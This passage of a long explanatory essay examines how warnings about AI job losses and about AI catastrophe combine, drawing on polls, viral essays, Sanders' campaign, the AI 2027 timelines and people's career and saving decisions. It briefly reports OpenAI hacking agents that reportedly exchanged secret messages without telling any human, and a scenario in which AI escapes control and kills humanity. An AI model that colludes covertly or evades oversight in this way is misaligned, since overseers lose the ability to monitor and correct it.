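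CNN also asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner about Amodei's scenario of 10 per cent growth with 20 per cent unemployment. Sojourner calculated that labour productivity would have to jump by about 30 per cent, which he called "wildly unprecedented". If unemployment rises from 4 to 20 per cent, about a sixth of workers lose their jobs, and the rest must each produce roughly 32 per cent more for total output to grow by 10 per cent. When offices adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s, productivity grew by only 2 to 3 per cent. Past evidence therefore makes the scenario hard to believe, although Amodei argues that AI will be unlike past technologies.

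After the September warnings, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, extended the objection to catastrophe. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". OpenAI and Anthropic wanted investors to value them at around a trillion dollars, and appearing to own the most powerful technology in history helped. He jokes that an AI able to end civilisation can surely also handle some work emails.

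The job forecast looks like a better advertisement than the warning of extinction. An employer deciding whether to buy Claude wants to know if it can do a junior analyst's work, and Amodei's forecast implies that it soon will. The extinction warning may bring regulation or scare customers away. But it can also support a reputation for safety, and Kahn notes that Anthropic's safety work has helped it win business customers by making its models more reliable.

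Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's latest precautions. On 30 November 2026 the company announced a waiting period before it uses new models to help improve later ones, and its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought the shares.

Coxon anticipated the objection and wrote that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". His best evidence is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left the company after four months, two months before he would have received any of them. He still has equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if people came to see AI as more powerful, but he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too. Coxon also says that executives express more fear in private than in public. If so, they are understating their fears in public, which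 would be odd for a marketing campaign, but outsiders cannot check this.

Other displays of sincerity require less sacrifice. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a one per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's stock market listing made them rich.

Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The company is also delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström, who thinks AI development should stop, compares this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would refuse to make it. Giving up valuable shares is therefore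 much better evidence than waiting two weeks.

Executives who sincerely believe their predictions can still be wrong. People who already believe that AI will be enormously powerful are probably more likely to work at Anthropic, so agreement among its staff may partly reflect who applied. Staff know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave, but this gives them no special insight into how many accountants a bank will employ in 2030.

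The sales-pitch objection can also be made against both alarming and reassuring forecasts. Serazio connects the alarm about extinction to the coming stock market listings, while 华尔街见闻 says executives stopped predicting a jobs disaster partly because they needed a good story for the same listings. Huang has a commercial motive too, since his company profits when businesses buy AI systems without worrying about the consequences. If a wish to please investors can explain both alarm and reassurance, listeners have a reason to be wary of executives in general, but that motive doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

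This wariness could make the two fears look more closely connected than they are. Someone who thinks AI executives exaggerate to attract investors will probably discount both predictions, while someone who thinks the executives are honest may accept both.

### How people can fear a warning from someone they distrust

Most Americans do not trust the executives making these predictions, but many are evidently afraid of AI anyway. In a poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September 2026, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29 per cent had not much, a total of 74 per cent. Only 3 per cent had a lot. In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two groups add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent of respondents must have been both distrustful and concerned.

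One explanation is that people expect a company to play down the dangers of its own products. When an executive says the product might kill everyone, a distrustful listener may conclude the truth is at least that bad. Senator Bernie Sanders used this reasoning when he responded to Coxon that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity. The argument is less convincing to anyone who thinks the warning is an advertisement.

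Distrust of AI companies' leaders can also cause both fears. Whether AI stays under control depends partly on whether the companies put safety first, and someone who considers their leaders reckless or greedy will expect them to cut corners. The same person may expect them to help employers replace workers without caring what happens to them. The Quinnipiac poll offers slight support for this: 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. But the question covered AI users in general, so respondents may have had criminals or foreign governments in mind rather than executives.

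Many people also hear the warnings from sources other than the executives. The day after Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Someone who would never trust Amodei on this might trust Hinton, a journalist or a friend, or might remember the claim and forget who made it. Quinnipiac University asked only about company leaders, so its figures do not show how much Americans trust researchers like Coxon who have left AI companies.

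People are less likely to be reassured by someone they distrust. When Altman says that there will be no jobs apocalypse, or Huang says that employment is growing, a sceptical graduate can attribute it to self-interest. Executives may therefore find it easier to raise both fears than to lower them, and people may keep worrying about a forecast after the executive who made it has withdrawn it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning or reassurance, randomly attributed to an AI executive, a former employee or an independent scientist, and then measuring both fears.

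## How do viral essays, campaigners and politicians join the two warnings?

People also hear about job loss and catastrophe from essayists and politicians, who choose which danger to put first and how to connect it to the other. Two essays about AI and work drew tens of millions of views in February 2026, but only one went on to warn of a loss of control over AI.

### Two viral essays

In *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, warned friends and family outside the industry that AI had taken over the technical part of his job and would soon do the same to theirs. X counted 73 million views in about three days, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026). X's counts are not always reliable, and a view doesn't mean someone read to the end.

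Shumer begins with his own work. He describes an app to an AI model, leaves for four hours and comes back to find it finished. He then explains that AI companies taught their models to code first because building better AI requires a lot of code, and that the models now help to build their successors. He concludes that law, finance, medicine and every other job done on a screen will follow. He turns to biological weapons, permanent surveillance states and AI that its makers can't control only near the end, so readers who stopped early would have missed those warnings.

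Shumer does not argue that job losses would lead to any of these dangers. Both halves of the essay depend on the belief that AI is improving very fast, so the essay could be a common cause of both fears.

The essay may also affect the two fears differently. Shumer suggests many ways to prepare for changes at work, such as paying for the best model, practising with it for an hour a day and building up savings. He suggests nothing similar for biological weapons. If a sense of control makes dangers seem smaller, as Lerner and Keltner argued, a reader could finish the essay less worried about their career than about humanity's future.

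Fortune published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which keeps the warning about jobs but omits the passage on catastrophe. Researchers could show some people the original, some the shorter version and others neither. If the shorter version raised fear of catastrophe, something in the warning about jobs must have caused it. Researchers would again need a third version, covering only AI's abilities, to rule out belief in fast progress as the cause.

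Critics mostly attacked Shumer for generalizing from programming to everything else. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Axios said he had confused the ability to write code with real taste. That criticism weakens his forecast about jobs more than his warning about control, because an AI that was good only at code could still break into computer systems.

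The other essay, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026), is an imaginary investment memo from June 2028. It reportedly drew more than 20 million views on X in a day. In its scenario, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and people who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, falls by 38 per cent. Real share prices fell in the week the essay was published, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this dip might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

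OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints the memo's preface, which describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". The authors evidently thought that being linked to warnings of extinction would put investors off. Fortune's headline called the memo a "doomsday essay" anyway, so someone who saw only the headline could easily have taken it for a warning about human extinction.

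*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities. Job adverts for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Citadel argued that even if AI can improve itself, businesses will not adopt it at the same speed. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also require far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing, and firms would keep their staff wherever AI cost more than a person. This last argument is slightly relevant to catastrophe too, because a shortage of computing power could slow an AI's self-improvement.

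Citadel also argued that total demand would not collapse, because the owners of AI would spend or invest their profits. But workers can do badly in a growing economy. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Citadel could therefore be right about the economy as a whole while young paralegals still have reason to worry.

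### Sanders and the "pro-human" coalition

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, first focused on job losses from AI. In October 2025 his office warned in a report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The following summer he proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and pay Americans $1,000 a year from it.

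On 3 September 2026, Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, this time without mentioning jobs. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) is about OpenAI's swarm of hacking agents. He wrote that more than 1,000 agents had exchanged secret messages and that none had told a human. Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence (*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Common Dreams, 2026).

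In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and warned of both dangers. He spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" and, as quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), of a "real possibility" that AI could escape control and threaten humanity's existence.

In her account, he lists job security alongside privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being among the things AI could damage. He apparently did not claim that unemployment would lead to extinction. He connects the dangers mainly by blaming the same people for them, the "Big Tech oligarchs" who he thinks have too much power over AI. That should appeal to the many Americans who distrust the leaders of AI companies.

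Sanders may have deliberately used jobs to interest voters in the larger warning. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, sees a "political playbook" for the 2028 election in the speech. It was to cite voters' discontent over jobs and well-being, then argue that fear for human survival was spreading too. But if Sanders thought people had to hear about jobs first, he probably would not have left them out in September. He may instead have become more afraid after learning what OpenAI's agents had done.

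He also told the Senate that voters had sent "an unmistakable message" in the November elections, when they passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres. But people can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without fearing for their jobs or for humanity.

Campaigners have tried to unite people who fear losing their jobs to AI with people who fear an AI catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit advocacy group, held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists some of the institute's principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that people should keep their agency and liberty. A translator who has lost work to AI and a researcher who fears a takeover could both agree with these principles, though they would mean different things by them.

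The speakers included Sanders, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the week before, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). The union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten also took part. Bannon had been interested in AI and jobs for some time. In May 2025, Axios contrasted him with Trump, who had been quiet about the risk.

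A coalition this broad can also lose supporters. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) condemned Sanders and the unions for allying with what it called the fascist right. People who care about workers but despise Bannon may prefer to campaign against job losses without him.

### What a warning about jobs does to voters

Until recently, politicians had little to say about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a paper from the Rockwool Foundation Berlin. They found that AI hardly appeared in the main parties' programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts in the United States, Germany and Italy. Yet 66 per cent of people in their survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

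The survey, which ran in October and early November 2024, included an experiment with 11,418 adults in the three countries. Some read nothing, while others read a statement by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then gave their views on policy and said whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

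| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not statistically significant) |

The paper's subtitle states that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. The pessimistic statement could have changed willingness to sign a petition by anywhere from about −1.7 to +3.3 points. A politician who warns about jobs can therefore expect more people to want action, but not many more to act. Only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition.

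The pessimistic statement also seems to have raised concern about work in general without making people more afraid for their own jobs. None of the statements significantly changed participants' estimates of their chance of losing their job to AI or automation within five years. Among people over 65, most of whom have no job to lose, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, while among those under 35 it had no clear effect. Battiston and colleagues compared many groups, so this difference could be due to chance, but it fits worry about society better than worry about oneself.

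The experiment is also a rough test of whether a warning about jobs increases other fears of AI. Participants gave two reasons for or against political intervention, and an AI model sorted these into categories such as job losses, security risks and harm to humanity. Among the 10,877 people who said they had paid full attention, the pessimistic statement raised mentions of job losses by 13.3 points but barely changed mentions of other arguments against AI (−0.1 points).

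If worry about jobs readily led to worry about humanity, the other arguments should have become more common too, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because people could give only two reasons, and those who named jobs could add just one more. The "other" category also appears to combine harm to humanity with more ordinary complaints, such as distrust of AI companies.

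When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of the statements on views about policy. One viral essay may likewise have little lasting influence on either fear unless people keep hearing the same message.

Battiston and colleagues think parties avoided AI because it was a poor issue for dividing voters. The statements tended to weaken people's existing opinions, and nobody knew who would lose most from the technology. Other researchers see more potential for conflict. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already matched party loyalties. Both findings could be right, since voters can split along party lines before politicians try to persuade them.

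The experiment also took place before AI became a campaign issue. McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, but admits that it did not appear in Gallup's latest poll of voters' top concerns.

Because the experiment had no warning of catastrophe, it can't show whether the two warnings work better together. To test this, researchers would need four groups: one that reads about jobs, one about catastrophe, one about both and one about neither. They would also need to measure both fears afterwards, as well as support for a policy. The groups would have to be very large. With 2,700 people in each, about as many as read each statement in the Rockwool experiment, they could reliably detect an extra effect of combining the warnings only if it was at least five points. The largest effect on willingness to sign in that experiment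 was 3.5 points.

### One campaign or two?

The best practical reason to join the warnings is that slower AI development might reduce both dangers. In the survey Dolan describes, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or prevent job losses, including heavy regulation and outright bans. They could support a pause to protect their jobs, while Coxon supported it to protect human survival. Joining the warnings may also strengthen the case about jobs, since Battiston and colleagues cite research in which promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat was AI or automation than when it was immigration or offshoring.

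The alliance is harder to maintain when its members have to agree on a law. A ban on superintelligence would do little for an accountant if existing methods can already automate office work, as Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes, and paying people $1,000 a year wouldn't stop an AI from escaping human control. McGuire discusses job losses, misuse and military competition in one warning, but proposes different remedies: safety tests before release, retraining and income support for displaced workers, and controls on technology exports to China. McGuire also thinks a draconian pause would be politically unsustainable, so a campaign that relied only on a pause might achieve nothing for workers.

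Joining the warnings also means that doubts about one can discredit the other. American unemployment would have to more than double from its June 2026 level within two years to match Citrini's scenario. If it doesn't, Citrini can reply that it never made a prediction. Sanders would have a harder time explaining why the nearly 100 million jobs he warned about had survived, and his opponents could use the mistake to dismiss his warning about extinction. People who consider extinction far-fetched may also stop listening to his warning about jobs, which might otherwise have persuaded them.

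Sanders told the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". This argument is much stronger for extinction than for job loss. Even a small chance of extinction can justify strong precautions because extinction is irreversible. But governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, and halting AI to protect those jobs would delay benefits such as better medicine. A campaigner who keeps the two warnings separate can therefore admit uncertainty about jobs without weakening the case for precautions against extinction.

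## Why do forecasts of imminent AI make careers feel pointless?

When people who believe these warnings plan their own lives, the date matters as much as the danger. A medical student trains for years before she earns much. If AI takes over doctors' work in 2065, she will have had a full career, but if it does so in 2032, she will barely have started. Extinction in 2032 would end her career at the same point.

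Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, made the argument in terms of work alone. In August 2025, Landymore reports, he told Forbes that full automation of the economy was maybe five or six years away, so each year at college was a year taken from a short career. On that forecast, someone who began a four-year degree that autumn would work for one or two years after graduating, while someone who skipped it would work for five or six. Even if tuition were free, the graduate would have to earn three to five times as much per year to match the other person's total earnings.

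Few people do this calculation, but many seem to share the feeling behind it. Alissa Quart told Marketplace in November 2026 that young people were "losing the narrative of your life", especially in jobs such as software engineering that used to offer a clear path. She had just met a software engineer who had become a baker and had got friends with similar training to do the same. Quart said many people believe that "even if AI is not replacing you right now, it will one day". Workers who have already watched AI take over their field may not need a forecast to feel this way. Menon and Zhang ran an experiment to test whether an earlier predicted date for advanced AI makes people more worried.

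A short AI timeline mainly reduces the reward for sacrifices made now, such as exams, student debt and dull junior years. Young people make most of these sacrifices. The timeline has little effect on the parts of a job that people enjoy at the time, such as good colleagues or, for a baker, a fresh croissant.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

The best-known scenario with a short timeline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), co-written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By late 2026 in the story, AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task.

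In the scenario's two endings, developers either slow down or keep racing. Racing can end with AI killing everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

Even if humanity survives AI, people's career plans might still fail. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, expects that if developers control AI, power will by default pass to a few dozen technology magnates and American officials. He thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair word for the result. A student who finds the scenario convincing therefore has reason to fear for work first and for humanity soon afterwards. Both fears would come from believing the same dates, so the scenario could cause both.

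When the *AI 2027* scenario appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but not a firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI, were later. The table shows how two authors' medians changed, based on AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a shift of about a year and a half.

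| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The changes came partly from comparing the scenario with real events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent.

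The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

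These changes would have been hard on anyone who planned a degree around them. Suppose a student started a four-year course in September 2025 and relied on Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. At first, AGI seemed due the year before she graduated. By January 2026 it seemed due about a year and a half after she graduated, by April around her graduation, and by November quite possibly before her final year. If she had dropped out because of one of these forecasts, she might have found that decision much harder to reverse than the forecast.

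People who followed only the news would have seen an even larger shift. The Irish Examiner reported in January that the new forecast date for superintelligence was 2034. AI Futures Project objected that reports like this compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a different kind of estimate from a new model. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, not seven. Readers who treated 2027 as a deadline probably worried too much in 2025 and then felt more relief than was warranted a few months later.

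### People who changed their plans

Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, is the student who feared that AGI would kill her before she graduated. She told Forbes that she expected human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios". According to Landymore, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to return to MIT. The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* recounts that Adam Kaufman left a physics and computer science course at Harvard to work on deceptive behaviour in AI at Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

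Both left university for jobs they thought mattered more, so neither gave up on a career. Hooper's *The MIT and Harvard Exodus* describes such students as racing to shape AI, not running away from it. For them, fear of catastrophe made a degree seem less useful and one kind of work urgent. Jurković's argument leads to the same decision without any fear of dying, so counting dropouts would not show which fear drove them.

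Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Sharon Korinek, who used to do senior finance work for private companies, had not gone back to an office job because she did not see the point. Her husband, Anton, is an economist whose simulations of wages under automation appear in warnings about job loss. The couple were not saving for college for their children, then aged eight and six, and took an extra, very expensive holiday instead.

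Other people have stopped saving because they expect extinction. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic that he no longer saved for retirement: "I just don’t expect the world to be around". Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* describes this as an extreme that some AI researchers have reached. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also doubted that humanity would survive until he reached retirement age.

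It is hard to find good figures on how common these reactions are. *No Fate But What We Make* calls the departures from Harvard and MIT a "rare dropout wave", but a few named students are not enough evidence of one. The same post cites a survey in which half of Harvard undergraduates thought the risk of extinction from AI was as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If even a tenth of those students had left, Harvard would have lost one undergraduate in twenty. That would surely have drawn attention, so most students who take the danger seriously evidently stay.

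The evidence on saving is even weaker. In January 2026 Business Insider asked newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving for retirement. About 200 replied, and 94 per cent said they would keep saving, according to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*. The other 6 per cent were only about a dozen people. They had chosen to answer, and they were responding to a promise of wealth rather than a threat of extinction.

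### The "permanent underclass"

Many technology workers who expect to survive also feel they are working to a deadline, because they fear ending up in the "permanent underclass" that Narayanan mentioned. The writer Jasmine Sun described the idea in The New York Times as a "limited window of time to build wealth" before AI and robots can fully replace human workers (quoted in *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass*, 2026). In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Sun (2026) says most of the people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". She adds that Silicon Valley warned about rogue AI for years before it began to worry about a permanent underclass.

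In May 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimated in a widely shared post that about 10,000 people who had worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire. He wrote that people earning less than $500,000, by contrast, could work all their lives and "never get there".

*The Permanent Grind Class* reports that the writer's acquaintances in Silicon Valley usually raised the subject as a joke but turned out to be working harder than ever, because they thought even a small chance of the theory being true was reason enough. When the writer asked how much money it would take to escape, the minimum seemed to be around $10 million. One friend said $50 million, so that his parents and siblings could have homes too.

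Someone who saved an entire $500,000 salary and paid no tax on it would need 20 years to reach $10 million. With only a few years left to earn it, almost no salary would be enough without a successful start-up or shares in an AI company. That may be why careers that most people would envy can feel pointless in San Francisco. People who believe the theory have a reason to work long hours now but little reason to begin long training, because only the next few years of work seem valuable.

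It also treats two different losses as one. City Journal objects that the phrase suggests lasting misery and destitution, not just reduced purchasing power, while many of the people worrying have well-paid jobs. A programmer with savings could lose her job and much of her status without becoming destitute. Sun's account and *The Permanent Grind Class* also describe people their writers knew, so they don't show how many technology workers, or other people, believe the theory.

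### What a degree is worth if AI is coming

A simple calculation illustrates how much either danger can reduce the value of a long training. The risks in it are assumptions, not forecasts. A student spends four years on a degree and then earns a fixed amount more each year for 40 years. She discounts future earnings at 3 per cent a year because money later is worth less to her than money now. She may also face a 3 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything and a 7 per cent yearly chance that AI makes her skill worthless.

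Each risk works like extra discounting, because a payment that may never come is worth less today. If *k* is the discount rate plus whichever risks apply, the premium due *t* years from now keeps a fraction e^(−*kt*) of its value. Adding this up from year 4 to year 44 gives the present value of the degree, measured in years of premium:

V = (e^(−4*k*) − e^(−44*k*)) / *k*

| Risks the student expects | *k* | Value of the degree in years' premium |
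|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 20.7 |
| Catastrophe | 0.06 | 11.9 |
| Worthless skill | 0.10 | 6.6 |
| Both | 0.13 | 4.5 |

Catastrophe alone takes away nearly nine years' premium, or 42 per cent. If the student already expects her skill to become worthless, adding catastrophe takes away only about two more years' premium, or 31 per cent of what remains, because a catastrophe in year 30 can't destroy earnings that AI ended in year 12. If each risk removed the same proportion as it does alone, the degree would be worth only 3.8 years' premium. The two fears therefore overlap in this calculation, and extinction takes less from someone who has already given up on her career because of automation.

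The calculation leaves out the loss of her life itself, so it doesn't show that people who expect to lose their work should be less afraid of dying.

Together, the two risks can also change a decision that neither would change alone. If the degree costs the equivalent of six years' premium in fees and lost wages, it is worth taking when the student expects only catastrophe (11.9 years) or only a worthless skill (6.6 years), but not when she expects both (4.5 years). A student who was barely willing to continue despite the news about jobs might therefore leave after reading about extinction, even though the second fear reduced the degree's expected value by much less than the first.

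### Saving or spending

Fear of job loss and fear of extinction both make long training less attractive, but they lead to opposite decisions about money. A person who expects to lose her job should save while she still has a salary. BlackRock, an asset manager that makes money when people invest, rightly points out that households which expect a change in wages can save more early and make less drastic changes later. A person who expects extinction, however, has no use for a pension and might as well enjoy the money now.

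Elon Musk offers a third view, that saving for retirement will be irrelevant because AI will create abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The online forum post *Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years and will either destroy humanity, which makes savings useless, or make everything so cheap that an extra dollar hardly matters.

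The argument leaves out the outcome that people in San Francisco worry about most, in which AI makes some people very rich and leaves others without wages. Savings would matter more than ever in that case, and they would also matter if AI developed more slowly than expected. Briefly's *Do you trust AI enough to stop saving for retirement?* reports that Business Insider asked seven experts on personal finance and AI, and all of them advised people to keep saving, partly because the gains from AI may be unevenly shared.

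In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) is optimistic about AI but still rejects Musk's advice. Schrager argues that people save and invest to protect themselves because nobody knows which future is coming. This is a good answer to Musk but a weaker one to Soares, since no investment protects against extinction. Even so, saving nothing would make sense only if Soares were very confident of extinction, because running out of money at 75 is much worse than dying with some unspent.

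Fear of job loss encourages saving and fear of catastrophe discourages it, so someone who has both may save about as much as before. A survey that found no change in saving would therefore not show that people were calm. The Korineks complicate this account because they saved less in response to an expected economic upheaval. But they were saving less for college, and a family that expects degrees to lose their value can sensibly do that while saving more for living expenses.

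### Evidence from the fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a cleaner test because it threatened people's lives without also threatening to automate their jobs. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod proposed that people who fear nuclear war expect a shorter future, and so are less willing to put off spending. His *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of American saving since the Second World War. Later studies describe the result as evidence that fear of war reduced saving.

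*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 per cent higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other influences on saving. That difference seems too large to be entirely an effect of fear. With only nineteen countries, a few unusual ones could account for much of it, and countries differ in many ways that are hard to adjust for.

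Data on individuals are more convincing. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down, and they planned to save less. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

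A common cause is still possible, since a fatalistic person might both expect war and neglect their pension. But three kinds of data show the same pattern, which makes it fairly plausible that some people who expect an AI catastrophe will also save less. The fear of war was widespread at the end of 1983, when 52 per cent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or more. By 1989 only 29 per cent did.

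If fear of catastrophe does lead people to save less, it could also make them more afraid of losing their jobs. Someone who has spent her savings or left university without a degree has less to fall back on, so each round of layoffs is a greater threat to her, even if the forecast of extinction hasn't changed her view of what AI can do. There seems to be no direct evidence of this effect among people worried about AI, but researchers could look for it by tracking people's savings and both fears over several years.

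### Should people plan for a later date?

Forecasters disagree widely, which is one reason to plan for a longer timeline. In a podcast debate in late November 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI more competent than any human expert was more likely than not to arrive before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave it about a 20 per cent chance, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, went further in August 2025, telling Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, but that was before METR's evidence of faster progress.

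Long plans also matter most if AI arrives late. A student who leaves university early may earn less for decades if the world doesn't end in 2028, while one who stays loses little if it does, provided she enjoyed her last two years there. In the example above, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the degree becomes worthless before she graduates and a 50 per cent chance of a normal career, the degree is still worth about 10.3 years' premium. Since it costs six years' premium, she should stay unless she thinks the chance of a normal career is below 29 per cent.

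Many people in the AI industry would say that it is. Even Erdil's median leaves less time than a normal 40-year career. If full automation arrived exactly in 2040, a student starting a degree at the end of 2026 would earn the premium for ten years, worth about 7.7 years' premium today. That is still more than the six years' premium the degree costs, but an expensive degree with a modest premium would no longer be worth it. Shorter or cheaper training would be a safer choice under almost any of these forecasts.

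Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people have overreacted to the November forecasts by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. For example, a student could take a leave of absence instead of dropping out, and a saver could reduce pension contributions instead of stopping them.

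People usually reply that planning for a later date wastes the years that matter most. Kaufman can't help prevent a catastrophe in 2028 by graduating in 2029, and if the danger comes later, other people will have time to work on it. This is a good reason for someone with a fair chance of doing useful safety work to leave before graduating. It doesn't apply to a trainee accountant, who would make nobody safer by dropping out and would need the qualification if the forecasts were wrong.

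## Does seeing one's own field automated make catastrophe more believable?

Many mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers wrote in 2026 about seeing AI overtake them at the work they know best. Most mourned their craft or worried about their jobs. Only a few became more afraid for humanity, and they had other reasons too.

### Mathematicians and computer scientists

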